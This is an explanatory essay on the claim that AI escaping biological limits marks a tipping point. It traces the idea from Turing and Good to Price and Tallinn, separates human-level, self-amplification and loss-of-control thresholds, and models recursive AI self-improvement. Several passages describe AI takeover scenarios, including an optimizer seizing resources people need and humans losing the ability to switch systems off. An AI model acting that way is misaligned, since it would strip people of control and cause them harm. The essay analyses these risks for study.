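# Intelligence Beyond Biology: The Claim of an Irreversible Tipping Point

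## What does it mean for intelligence to escape biology, and who called it a tipping point?

Intelligence would escape biology if abilities that have so far depended on evolved brains came to exist in machines, or in human minds altered by technology, without the limits that evolution set. The philosopher Huw Price put the idea in these terms in November 2012, when he predicted that the escape would come in this century or the next. Two months later he called it a tipping point and said it was far from clear that it would be good news for human beings. His argument goes back at least to Alan Turing, and people still dispute most of its parts.

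A tipping point is where a small change sets off a large one that then sustains itself. Some tipping points are reversible. A capsized canoe, for example, stays capsized unless its crew rights it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across the range of intellectual tasks, while a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend and value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Price and his colleagues used "existential risk" slightly differently, to mean catastrophic risks to the species from human technology, which excludes asteroids and volcanoes.

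### From a taxi to a research centre

Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, describes sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. He was in the city that August for a conference of FQXi, a body that funds research on foundational questions in physics. A blogger who heard him speak there described the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). According to the blogger, Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and he feared that such AIs would wipe them out. The blogger thought AI would take much longer to develop, and did not really see why anyone should mind a more intelligent species taking over, as long as nobody suffered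 in the transition.

Price took it more seriously. He knew the thesis in outline, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. He was moving to Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, and he knew Martin Rees there, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who had long warned that human technology, especially biotechnology, might threaten human survival. Price introduced the two men, and the three set about founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The university announced the plan in November 2012.

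In that announcement, Price said that humanity "may well be facing" one of the major shifts in its history at some point "this century or next". He was slightly firmer with the Associated Press, calling intelligence's escape from biology "a reasonable prediction" for the same period (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). After that, he said, "we're no longer the smartest things around" and risk being at the mercy of machines whose interests do not include ours.

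Price's prediction is easy to satisfy because its window runs until the year 2200. He offered it as a judgement, with no model behind it, and said in the same announcement that nobody could predict the change with certainty. His other remarks on timing lean towards the earlier part of the window. In *Artificial intelligence*, an August 2012 article in The Conversation on whether people could keep AI "in the box", he and Tallinn had noted that some trends pointed to the middle of this century. They cited a study by the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of when computers might be able to emulate a scanned human brain. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, Price (2016) wrote that most AI specialists thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not within the century.

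### The argument of 2013

The phrase "tipping point" comes from Price's New York Times essay of 27 January 2013. He bases his argument there on three propositions. First, the level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents. Second, that intelligence is nonetheless essential to us, because it is more or less who we are and the reason for our success. Third, technology is likely to let people bypass the biological constraints, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable capabilities.

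The case for contingency rests on the constraints evolution worked under. A brain has to fit through a mammalian birth canal, survive a mobile life in a hazardous environment, and run on very little energy. It also has to be within reach of mutation and selection over some tens of millions of years, starting from whatever animals existed at the time. Price put the brain's energy use at about 1,000 calories a day in 2013, and at 20 watts, or roughly 400 calories a day, in 2016. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since a machine can draw as much power as its owners will pay for. If these limits explain why human intelligence is at its current level, there is no reason to expect that level to be a natural ceiling, but this doesn't show that anyone can build something higher. Price grants that biology may have hit a fundamental maximum despite these limits, though he would not bet on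 it.

Price makes two claims when he calls intelligence essential to us. The first is about identity. If our minds changed enough, it would no longer be clear who "we" were. The second is about power, and most of the worry depends on it. If intelligence is what lets humans control their environment, then something much more intelligent might take that control away.

Price's own account reveals a weakness in the claim about power. He says that the human biological endowment has been essentially constant for many thousands of years, but also that humans have recently become much better at controlling nature. A constant endowment can't explain that recent change, so much of it must have come from science, tools and institutions. Price does allow, in a parenthesis, that cultural inheritance may play a role. A machine as clever as one person would therefore not have the power of a civilisation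 through its intelligence alone. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because machines can draw on the same libraries that people do and can copy what they learn from one machine to another.

Price calls the likelihood of a technological bypass the most contested of the three claims. He responds to doubters mainly by asking what machines could do, and leaves aside the question of what intelligence is.

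Price compares human intelligence to a mountain, such as Mount Fuji, on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height lets them dominate the surrounding country, and its shape has become part of their sense of themselves. In all that time the mountain has hardly changed. Now technology may raise or reshape it, or create other peaks, perhaps higher ones and in shapes nobody can yet imagine. The comparison explains why Price treats AI differently from other powerful inventions. Steam engines and antibiotics changed what people could do, but not the kind of mind that decided how to use them. An invention that changes that mind, or adds a stronger one, removes what made every earlier upheaval "business as usual".

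Price's conclusion is mild, and he writes that he has not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. He claims that humans are nearing the point where intelligence escapes biology, that he knows of no compelling grounds for confidence that they will come through it in reasonable shape, and that without such grounds there is "cause for concern". He does not try to prove that harm is likely, and the essay gives little positive evidence of danger. He argues that the stakes put the burden of proof on the people offering reassurance, much as a passenger wears a seat belt without expecting a crash. Price later made this a general rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

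The three propositions also don't specify a speed. All of them could be true in a world where machine ability gradually overtook human ability over two hundred years, with each generation adjusting as it went, and that world would have no tipping point. Price's claim of a tipping point relies on an older idea, which he credits to the statistician I. J. Good.

### Older versions of the idea

Little in the essay was new to people who followed the subject. A user who linked to it on LessWrong, under the title *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, remarked that nothing in it was unfamiliar to the forum, where members had discussed AI risk for years. The basic fear dates from the Victorian era. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted a time when machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world".

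Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, voiced the fear once actual computers existed. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, said that once machine thinking had started it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951, that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

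Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake humans. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this rapid acceleration, which would leave human intelligence far behind, an "intelligence explosion."

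He did not expect progress to stop at the human level either. He thought it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary abilities, but that if someone could build one, a machine costing twice as much would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He judged it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century, but it did not.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage almost always drop that condition, along with the opening sentence about survival. Price and Tallinn dropped the condition too. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* also describes a biographical note that Good wrote about himself, in the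 third person, on receiving a computing award in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his old opening line. He thought that "we are lemmings" and believed that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the explosion its most famous name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called it a "singularity", a point past which existing models of the world no longer apply. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that the mathematician Stan Ulam paraphrased. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress speeding up, while Vinge meant the creation of intelligence greater than human, followed by "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He listed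 four ways it might come about: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, interfaces so close that computer and user become one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. His list thus included both of the options Price offers, building machines and altering minds, twenty years earlier. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

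Tallinn found the argument in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than a thousand of Yudkowsky's articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them in order. He presented his own version, the "intelligence stairway", in a lecture at Cambridge in February 2012. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarises it as a succession of agents that control the Earth's future, each replaced by one it created. Self-replicating genetic material came first, and the evolution that acted on it produced humans, whose technology is now replacing evolution as the main force shaping the future. Tallinn placed AGI, an intelligence explosion and the loss of human control just ahead, at more or less the same time.

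### Three different thresholds

The phrase "tipping point" is ambiguous here because it covers three events that need not coincide. At the human-level threshold, machines match people across the range of intellectual tasks. At the self-amplification threshold, AI's contribution to AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of that research, so gains compound. After the loss-of-control threshold, people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future.

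Price moves among all three in the 2013 essay. When he introduces Good's idea, the decisive moment is self-amplification, when machine intelligence "could take over its own process of improvement". When he asks how far off the tipping point is, he discusses human level, asking whether machines will ever be as intelligent as brains or more so. When he wonders who "we" would be afterwards, one possibility he imagines is that superior machines are in control.

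He and Tallinn had separated these more clearly in their article for The Conversation. First, machine ability rises to the level of human ability, which stays flat. Then computers become better programmers than people, and technological progress starts to run at "the speed of silicon". Finally, people risk yielding control of the planet to intelligences that are indifferent to them. But the article presents these as stages of a single story and gives little reason why one must lead to the next. The University of Cambridge's announcement doesn't separate the stages at all. Its writer treats AGI as a modern name for Good's ultraintelligent machine, although Good had defined his machine as far beyond any human. The writer also suggests that computers might leave humanity behind "permanently" at the moment when they can program as well as people.

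Of the three, only self-amplification fits the definition of a tipping point without further argument. A machine just above human level may have almost the same effects as one just below it. Loss of control is lasting by definition, but people could lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another, with no moment at which a small change set off a large one.

Machines could also reach human level and then stay near it for a long time, if each further gain required more research than the new machines could supply. Vinge described roughly this kind of failure, in which engineers cannot automate the growing complexity of their own design work and progress in hardware levels off. Human-level machines would not necessarily be out of control, either. In Turing's warning, humans are humbled but can still turn off the machines' power.

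Self-amplification can begin before AI reaches human level, because AI research requires programming, mathematics and experiment but not skill at nursing or diplomacy. Price and Tallinn partly recognized this in 2012, when they qualified their worry about computers as intelligent as humans by adding that the domains that matter are those that drive technological progress. There is also no contradiction in the idea of an intelligence explosion that stays under human control. Good hoped for one in 1965, though he later came to doubt that a docile ultraintelligent machine was a realistic hope.

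People might lose control before either of the other thresholds is reached. Price's example is the "dumb optimizer", a machine with a simple goal, such as producing furniture, which calculates that it could greatly increase its output by taking over resources that people need to live. Such a machine could not write philosophy and would not have to improve itself. The example is less clear-cut than the others, because taking those resources against human resistance would require considerable skill at planning, and one may doubt how dumb the machine could be. In a slower version that avoids this difficulty, people might come to depend on many limited systems until switching them off would do too much harm.

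People who merged closely enough with their computers would also have left the old biological constraints behind, in Price's sense, even if no machine had matched a human on its own and nobody had lost control of anything.

A date for "the tipping point" therefore means little unless we know which event it refers to. Good's failed forecast was for a machine far more intelligent than any human. Vinge's window, which has four years left, is for greater-than-human intelligence by any of his four routes. Price's "this century or next" is for the escape from biology, which in practice he equates with machines at or above human level. Someone could consistently accept Price's date, expect self-amplification much sooner, and believe that people will never lose control.

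The phrase has since spread well beyond Price and drawn critics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, object to "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points" and would rather people focus on how companies and institutions build AI into society now. Their objection is fair when someone gives a probability for a tipping point without saying what would change. It is weaker against a claim about one named threshold, since each of the three requires different evidence. For human level, the evidence is how machines perform across the whole range of tasks. For self-amplification, it is whether AI's help with research grows faster than the research gets harder. For loss of control, it is whether people still can, and would, switch a system off.

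## How far above human intelligence could machines go?

No known law of nature would stop machines at the human level, and they can already far exceed a brain in speed, memory and sheer numbers. It is harder to say how much those advantages add to their ability, because this varies greatly between kinds of task, but in 2026 they turned out to add a great deal in mathematics.

### What biology limits, and what machines pay instead

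The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, though only loosely, since a newborn's brain is about a third of its adult size and does most of its growing afterwards. A machine can fill a warehouse, but signals take longer to cross a larger machine. The philosopher David Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, puts the speed of impulses in the optic nerve at a sluggish 100 metres per second or so. At that speed, an impulse would cross a brain 15 centimetres wide in about 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in an optical fibre covers some 300 kilometres in the same time, so a machine as wide as a small country could send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. But a processor running at three billion cycles a second would go through more than four million cycles before the signal arrived, which is why engineers pack their chips so tightly.

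A brain also has to run on about 20 watts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers themselves). That would run about 47 million brains, or about nine million people if we count the whole body, which uses roughly 100 watts. A machine therefore isn't bound by the brain's energy limit if its owners can pay for the electricity. The comparison also shows how efficient brains are, since it is far from clear that Colossus 2 does as much thinking as 47 million people.

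In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) grant that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. But engineers keep making machines more efficient, while the brain's efficiency stays the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

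Few neurons can fire more than several hundred times a second, while a processor runs at billions of cycles a second. This doesn't make a machine ten million times faster at thinking, because the brain has some 80 billion neurons working at once, and a large language model has to do billions of arithmetic operations for each word it produces. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to match a brain. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that matching it would take a billion calculations a second. For the whole brain he extrapolated to ten trillion a second, the equivalent of ten thousand supercomputers of the day. A single graphics chip now does more than that, but such chips existed for years before anyone had a program with anything like human abilities, so either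 Moravec's estimate was much too low or arithmetic was never the main difficulty.

Where speed does carry over, it matters a lot. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

People also have to learn nearly everything in one lifetime. Today's models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, but they need far more data. A child learns to talk from about a hundred million words at most, whereas developers train large models on trillions. People also keep learning every day, whereas Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the clear weaknesses of current systems. Drawing on the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, they add that fast communication could be a disadvantage for machines. Because humans can communicate only slowly, they have to reduce the world to abstractions, which a machine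 without that limit may never need to form. Training on human writing seems to pass many of our abstractions on to machines, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

Copying may matter most. When a surgeon dies, the skill is lost, and each successor needs years of training. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including whatever its memory holds, and run as many copies as their computers can support. Copies of one model can also pool what they learn by exchanging the adjustments to their internal settings. But each copy needs its own hardware and power, and identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so a million of them may be much less useful than a million different experts.

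### Could a machine match a brain at all?

All this matters little if machines can't do what brains do. The sceptics Price had in mind in 2013 pointed to AI's poor record or to some fundamental difference between minds and computers, or complained that nobody can define intelligence.

He answers the complaint about the word "intelligence" by telling people to ask what intelligence does instead. Humans stand out from other species because they are so much better at controlling their environment, so the question is whether machines could do that better still. He thinks objections to the word "control" are weak, because machines already drive cars. He responds in much the same way to differences between minds and computers. Computers may never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he sees no reason they would need to in order to control the Earth more effectively than we do.

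This answers the complaint about the word well. It is a weaker reply to the alleged difference, because controlling a planet is a much larger job than driving a car and might require an ability that machines lack.

Price's more direct answer has two parts. The first, which he calls the "blow to the head", is that the brain's tricks are all there for us to inspect in the matter inside our skulls, and anyone who understood them could in principle reproduce them artificially. In the second, the "blow from below", he challenges the sceptic to say how far AI could get, perhaps to the level of fish or early mammals, and, wherever they draw the line, what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. He had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

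Pearce's answer puts the line about as low as Price's fish. He thinks brains have been quantum computers for some 540 million years, and that this is how they bind separate sights and sounds into one conscious experience. If so, ordinary digital computers would never be conscious, and could never understand pain, pleasure or anything else that one has to feel to understand. Pearce calls his link between physics and experience little more than philosophical hand-waving, and he acknowledges the physicist Max Tegmark's objection that a warm, noisy brain would destroy the required quantum states too quickly for them to be useful.

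Even if Pearce is right, Price could reply that a machine with no experiences might be very good at achieving its goals. Pearce denies this, arguing that such a machine would have to predict and defeat people's actions in real time, which he says is computationally intractable. But generals and chess players beat their opponents without calculating every possible move, and it isn't obvious why a machine would have to.

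A more ordinary difficulty with the challenge is that machines don't gain abilities in the order evolution produced them. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet years later Pearce pointed out that a bumblebee easily outclassed a walking robot in unfamiliar surroundings. A sceptic therefore needn't name a single evolutionary step where machines must stop, because machines could lack something from several steps at once.

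The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments for human-level AI that are more precise versions of Price's points. The first, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. Several philosophers have denied that the mind works like a computer program. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a conventional program either, since engineers could also exploit any unusual physical process that brains use. Others, including John Searle, say that a simulated brain might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

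He argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Any creature that can ask how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, however small the odds, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

The emulation argument is the safer of the two for showing that machine intelligence is possible, but it only supports intelligence at the human level. A better emulation of a brain is a more exact copy of a person. Chalmers distinguishes such methods from "extendible" ones, which engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He notes that ordinary reproduction isn't extendible either, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Artificial evolution and machine learning are extendible,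 and developers use machine learning to make today's systems.

This takes the case past human level, but not very far. Chalmers reserves the term "superintelligence" for something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. To argue that machines could reach that level, he relies on AI systems designing better AI systems, because no argument from brains or evolution is enough by itself.

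### Are brains already near the limit?

Price allowed that biology might have reached a maximum. Chalmers considers a more modest version, in which better minds are possible but minds like ours have no easy path to them. People might also be just clever enough to create something as clever as themselves and no cleverer. He finds neither idea very plausible but doesn't rule either out.

The best design for a brain that runs on 20 watts, fits in a skull and serves an animal that has to find food may be far from the best design for a machine that fills a building and has its own power station. The brain's efficiency is still the best reason to take seriously the possibility that it is near the limit of possible intelligence, since evolution has clearly done a good job with the power available. But Price and Vold suggest that physics may allow machines to improve on the brain as much as the Webb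 Space Telescope improves on the naked eye. Human biology also occasionally produces someone like John von Neumann, so average human intelligence, at least, is not the limit.

Machines will still have limits. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy it takes to erase information, and problems that no program can solve. There are also practical limits, since experiments on living things can go no faster than the biology they study, and building a factory takes time however intelligent the designer is. Some tasks also leave very little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could only draw with a careful child.

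As the report says, limits like these don't show whether a specific achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. It describes AI levelling off near human intelligence as unlikely, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together, and predicts that progress will stop when adding computing power is no longer worthwhile.

### More than one kind of intelligence

Machines can be "far above human intelligence" only if there is a scale of intelligence on which humans can be placed, and many people doubt that there is. A person can be very good at algebra and bad at judging how other people feel. Psychologists do find correlations between human abilities, but these may not hold in machines.

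Chalmers restates the argument without a general scale of intelligence. He replaces intelligence with particular capacities, such as programming, and asks which others rise with them. Machines that become superhuman programmers may well become better at science too, but there is much less reason to expect them to become wise or happy. This saves the argument but narrows it. It no longer predicts that machines will surpass people at everything, only that they will improve in whatever capacities rise with the first one, and someone has to find out which those are.

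Genewein and colleagues instead use a universal scale, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run AIXI or calculate the score exactly.

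So we can define a single scale on which humans are nowhere near the top, but it may not be the right scale. Most of the environments it covers interest nobody, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance across all of them may not be what matters in our world. They also expect real systems to be "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. That seems to describe AI in 2026 better than any single number.

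### Brains, libraries and laboratories

If much of human power comes from culture and institutions, as Price's own account suggests, then a superintelligence should be compared with organized groups of people rather than a single brain. Genewein and colleagues accept this, so their definition requires a superintelligence to at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because human ability rises as tools improve. Without this limit, people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

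The objection is strongest for institutions, since machines can read what people have written. A laboratory needs technicians, suppliers, permits and the trust of the people who fund it, and none of these comes from thinking harder. Institutions would be hard for machines to take over unless the people who run them chose to hand over the work.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence so far of how these arguments work out in practice. In *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, published in May 2026, Joseph Howlett described the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that hardly anyone was trying to solve. In August he reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge,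 a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

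Mathematicians proved an analogous statement long ago, with functions in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on the fact that an expression can vanish several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified problem, and guided the work to the right analogous situation. That led them to chains of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates some of the missing repetition. For a sum that runs up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced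 me" near the end of the work.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Alpöge published no paper with it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the code is likely more Lean than humans have ever written. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the same as the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). So the hypothesis is true, but people don't yet understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable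 travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

This makes it hard to believe that human brains are near the limit for mathematics. People had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, and Alpöge's timeline of the final advances covers less than six weeks. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

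Alpöge's role complicates the comparison. He is a serious number theorist who spent months guiding Claude, so one could credit the result to their partnership. That is harder to say of OpenAI's October results on more than 370 problems, because most of them came from a single prompt. Those results also show how uneven the ability is. Mowshowitz reported in an October post, *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten produced no reported result.

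The objection about culture also still holds, in a weaker form. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude had inherited all of that work from people, but so had every living number theorist.

How far this extends beyond mathematics depends partly on how easily results can be checked. A program can check whether a proof in Lean is correct, so an AI system can try a huge number of ideas and find out which ones work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. That includes a lot of programming and engineering, and Yudkowsky particularly fears that it includes making better AI. It doesn't obviously include diplomacy or judging character, where nobody can quickly run and score thousands of attempts.

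### Redesigning the brain

Price's escape from biology also includes altering our own minds, which Pearce thinks is how superintelligence will arise. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines people using AI to edit their own genes, first one at a time, then in clusters, and eventually by the hundred, with each round making them better at the next. He argues in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* that small changes could have large effects, because humans and chimpanzees are fairly close genetically. If he is right about that, we have one more reason to doubt that the human brain is close to the maximum possible intelligence.

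Chalmers expects enhancement of this kind to be a first stage at best. A brain with a biological core keeps its slow neurons and perhaps other architectural limits, so beyond some point a machine without that core should pull ahead. Pearce concedes that genetic self-improvement looks too slow to compete with computers, but replies that better AI will speed up the editing. A child with edited genes would still need some twenty years to grow up and join the research, whereas Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to proving it, with Alpöge's help, in about three months.

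## Why would progress tip instead of climbing steadily?

Machines could far surpass human ability at a steady pace. Progress would tip only if AI speeds up AI research by more than that research gets harder, because each improvement would then bring the next one sooner. Most published estimates lean slightly towards acceleration, but most of their ranges also include the opposite, and they leave out obstacles that could decide the outcome.

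### How AI research could feed on itself

An explosion like the one Good described could start with AI that only does AI research. The AI wouldn't have to be better at the work than people if enough copies of it were running.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with two steps. AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The larger workforce then produces AI that is more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again.

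That workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate holds only if AI at the level of a human expert costs no more to run than today's systems, and the first versions could cost far more.

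Genewein and colleagues explain that research can improve AI through better code and designs, better training data, or a better division of labour among AI systems. DeepMind's program AlphaZero improved through data, reaching superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games. Most analysts concentrate on software because improvements to it feed back into research fastest. A company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. These analysts therefore assume a fixed amount of compute (the hardware and processing used to train, test and run AI) and ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate rapidly.

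New ideas get harder to find, which works against the loop. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easy ones are caught first. He notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a billion dollars of research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put vastly more people and money into the work. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

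### When does the loop win?

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this race, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it does on a given computer, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

rate of increase in A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate, unless more researchers join.

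While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI takes over all of it. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ ÷ β, the returns to research effort, and growth accelerates only when r is above 1. The ratio is also the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, one doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supplies more than enough artificial researchers for the next round.

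For example, if β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before when r = 1.2, and about 15% more when r = 0.8.

| r | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |

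At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 years in total. But AI would run into computational and physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

The table also shows that this kind of tipping need not be sudden. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take 10.3 years at r = 0.99 and 9.7 years at r = 1.01. Crossing the threshold changes the long-run course of progress but changes its speed very little at first. A quick explosion would require r to be well above 1.

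An older version of the argument left out the growing difficulty. Chalmers quotes a 1996 piece by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AI does the work, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In the growth model, this is the case where β is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of work. The history of chips suggests that later doublings take more work.

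### Why the threshold isn't a level of intelligence

The calculation with r assumes that AI already does all of the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for a mixture of people and machines. It defines a reproduction number much like the one for a disease. An epidemic grows if each infection causes more than one other, and AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original.

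The number has three ingredients. The recursive gain is how much better AI would raise the productivity of research if nothing got in the way. The transmitted share is the part of that gain that survives testing, review and training and ends up in the next system. The hardening of the frontier is how fast further progress gets more difficult. The formula is:

reproduction number = transmitted share × recursive gain ÷ hardening

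Suppose the gain is 0.9 and the hardening is 0.5. If half the gain gets through, the number is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 0.90, and the effects of each improvement fade. Now suppose the company reviews AI-written work more efficiently, so that 60% gets through. The number rises to 1.08 and improvements start to compound, although the company's AI model has not changed. A moderately good model in a well-organized laboratory could therefore be past the threshold when a brilliant one whose ideas wait months for approval is not.

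This agrees with the growth model. If AI does all the research and nothing gets lost on the way, the gain is λ, the hardening is β, and the reproduction number is r.

More money or more human researchers would speed up progress without necessarily changing the reproduction number, because in the simplest version of the model they accelerate the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. An improvement cannot help with research until developers have built it into a working system, and Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast gains can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.08 and a six-month delay, a small lead would take at least 4.5 years to double, however quickly everything else happened.

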